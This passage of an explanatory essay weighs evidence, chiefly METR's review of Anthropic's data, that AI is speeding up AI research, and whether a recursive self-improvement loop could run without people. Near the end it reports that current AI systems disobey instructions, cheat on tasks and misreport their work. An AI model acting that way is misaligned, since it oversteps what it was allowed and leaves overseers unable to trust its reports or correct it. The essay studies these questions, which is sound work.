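Part of the evidence was an index that combines scores from many benchmarks. METR compared how fast Anthropic's scores on this index had risen before and after October 2025:

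| Analysis | Growth compared with the earlier rate |
|---|---|
| Main estimate | 1.9 times |
| 95% confidence interval | 1.5 to 2.8 times |
| Other reasonable methods of analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from all developers | 1.4 times |

The confidence interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. Brinsa (2026) explains in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that it leaves out uncertainty about which models to include. The other methods fitted the data about equally well in most cases, even though one of them found almost no acceleration. Anthropic's models had also improved relatively slowly before late 2025, which may make the later rise look larger than it is.

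Bot Mutiny gives two possible reasons why the figure for all developers is lower. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or its models may be less closely tuned to benchmarks than those of other companies. Only the first would mean that the 1.9 figure exaggerates the acceleration.

METR also estimated how much of the acceleration came from AI. It confidently ruled out faster growth in training compute. It thought other factors probably played a large role in late 2025, but that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the increase by October 2026. If the contributions add up, Anthropic would have been improving its models about 1.2 times as fast as before without AI's help, and twice as fast with it. The 80% is a subjective judgement, and Anthropic's staff disagreed about the figure. One researcher told METR that people used to skip experiments that took a day or two to program and now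 try many more of them. Another thought hiring had probably contributed most.

In informal polls, staff said on average that the best internal model made them 12 times faster at their own work. METR gave this little weight. In May, METR (2026) had criticised Anthropic's use of a staff survey, partly because people find it hard to judge such effects accurately. Even if the 12-fold figure were accurate, the overall speed-up could be only twofold, because an experiment that takes an afternoon to prepare may still have to wait for compute. Lambert's argument predicts this kind of gap.

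#### What Anthropic removed

Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying the details could help other developers move faster. METR was free to publish its main conclusions and to state where they depended on redacted material. It also listed the important evidence it could not discuss.

Outsiders therefore can't check how METR weighed the competing explanations, and METR acknowledged that readers had to rely on its judgement more than it would like. Much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organisations were unsure how to combine it, so the redactions don't suggest that METR was hiding a clear answer. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder whom Brinsa quotes, agreed that AI was speeding up research but found it "hard to say exactly how much".

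The evidence for some speed-up is nevertheless strong, because AI now does a large share of the work and an outside organisation with access to internal data found faster progress. The evidence for a speed-up close to twofold is weaker and comes from a single company.

### Does the speed-up grow with each model?

Progress accelerates in the sense of *r* above 1 only if the speed-up keeps increasing. The share of Anthropic's research and development that Claude led rose quickly between March and August 2026, but a larger share does not necessarily bring a proportionally larger speed-up.

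In August, Anthropic estimated that AI had made its research nearly twice as fast. The public version of its report said that the speed-up had not yet reached a factor of two. According to Brinsa, the private version put the central estimate just below two, and METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of its main indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its July models was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

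Anthropic's safety policy also sets a threshold for dramatic acceleration. The company crosses it when AI raises the pace of progress to twice the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) argues from METR's findings that this has already happened. She adds that a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year if the acceleration compounds.

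The amount of progress to expect depends heavily on whether the pace keeps increasing. Suppose AI has doubled the pace of progress. If the pace then stays the same, three years would bring six years' worth of progress at the old rate. If it doubles again every year, they would bring 2 + 4 + 8 = 14 years' worth. The two cases are identical in the first year, and METR's data cover only about one year since the change. Its newest data, on unreleased models, made a lasting change look more plausible than a one-time jump, but a lasting change doesn't necessarily mean that the pace will keep increasing.

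In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) reads METR's report as finding no bottlenecks or strongly diminishing returns so far. This is some evidence against Lambert's view, but it is weak evidence about later stages, because a bottleneck such as compute for experiments may only become serious once there are far more AI researchers. Ord argues more generally that measurements over a limited period can neither confirm nor rule out an explosion without strong assumptions about the shape of the curve.

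Leading companies have also kept adding compute. A software-driven explosion would require progress to accelerate while compute and the number of human researchers stay fixed. Chan and colleagues conclude that the productivity gains from AI are not yet large enough for that, although newer systems are probably getting close. The speed-up is plausibly growing with each model, but nobody has yet shown this in a comparison that holds everything else constant. The comparison on Weco's AIDE² came closer to such a test, though on a much smaller loop, and found no clear difference.

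### Would the loop continue without people?

Besides carrying out research tasks, a loop that runs without people has to decide which tasks are worth doing, notice when a whole approach is wrong, and replace it. A Tsinghua-led study of agents that post-train other models similarly distinguishes carrying out a plan from rethinking it. Post-training turns a model that only predicts text into a useful assistant.

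Suppose an agent plans to improve a model's mathematics by training it on 10,000 worked solutions. Executing the plan means preparing the data, starting the run and fixing any errors. If the score hardly moves, the agent may try 20,000 solutions, then a smaller step size. Rethinking the plan might mean discovering that the model's errors come from how it interprets the questions rather than from its mathematics, so it needs different data. An agent that is excellent at executing plans but poor at rethinking them would work through any plan quickly and then stop making progress.

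Lambert has a related doubt about PostTrainBench, a benchmark of how well agents can post-train models. He thinks more than 90% of the difficulty in good post-training is in gaining the last 1% to 3% of performance, especially without making the model worse at other things. An agent could therefore do well on a single measure and still be unable to produce a leading model.

AI systems have completed some larger pieces of research by themselves. Chan and colleagues describe a system that generated ideas, ran experiments and wrote a paper that passed peer review at a workshop, though workshops can have lower standards than main conferences. In another project, AI systems found better solutions to a safety research problem than human experts had. But these systems disobey instructions, cheat on tasks and misreport their work, so people still have to intervene. GPT-6 fails some of OpenAI's debugging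 tasks that experienced researchers can solve in hours or days.

Anthropic, which would like to automate more of AI development, wrote in June 2026 that a system able to design and develop its own successor with full autonomy would amount to recursive self-improvement. It said, "We are not there yet", and added that reaching that point is not inevitable. By October, Brinsa reports, its staff described early signs of more autonomous work in parts of model training. METR's findings still mainly concerned AI that helps people do research.

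Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 AI researchers in August and September 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*. Most expected AI to progress from an assistant to an autonomous developer, but they disagreed about what would happen after that. Academics were more sceptical of explosive growth than researchers at the leading companies, who know more about their own systems but may also have more reason to believe in them. Only 25 of the 182 people invited took part, so the interviews show the range of opinion better than how common each view is.

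The claim that the loop would continue without people therefore has the least support of the three. To test it directly, researchers would give AI systems a fixed supply of compute, let them design and train several generations of models with no human decisions, and compare the gains from each generation. The systems would also have to choose the research direction, because a loop that carries out a human plan still depends on the people who wrote it.
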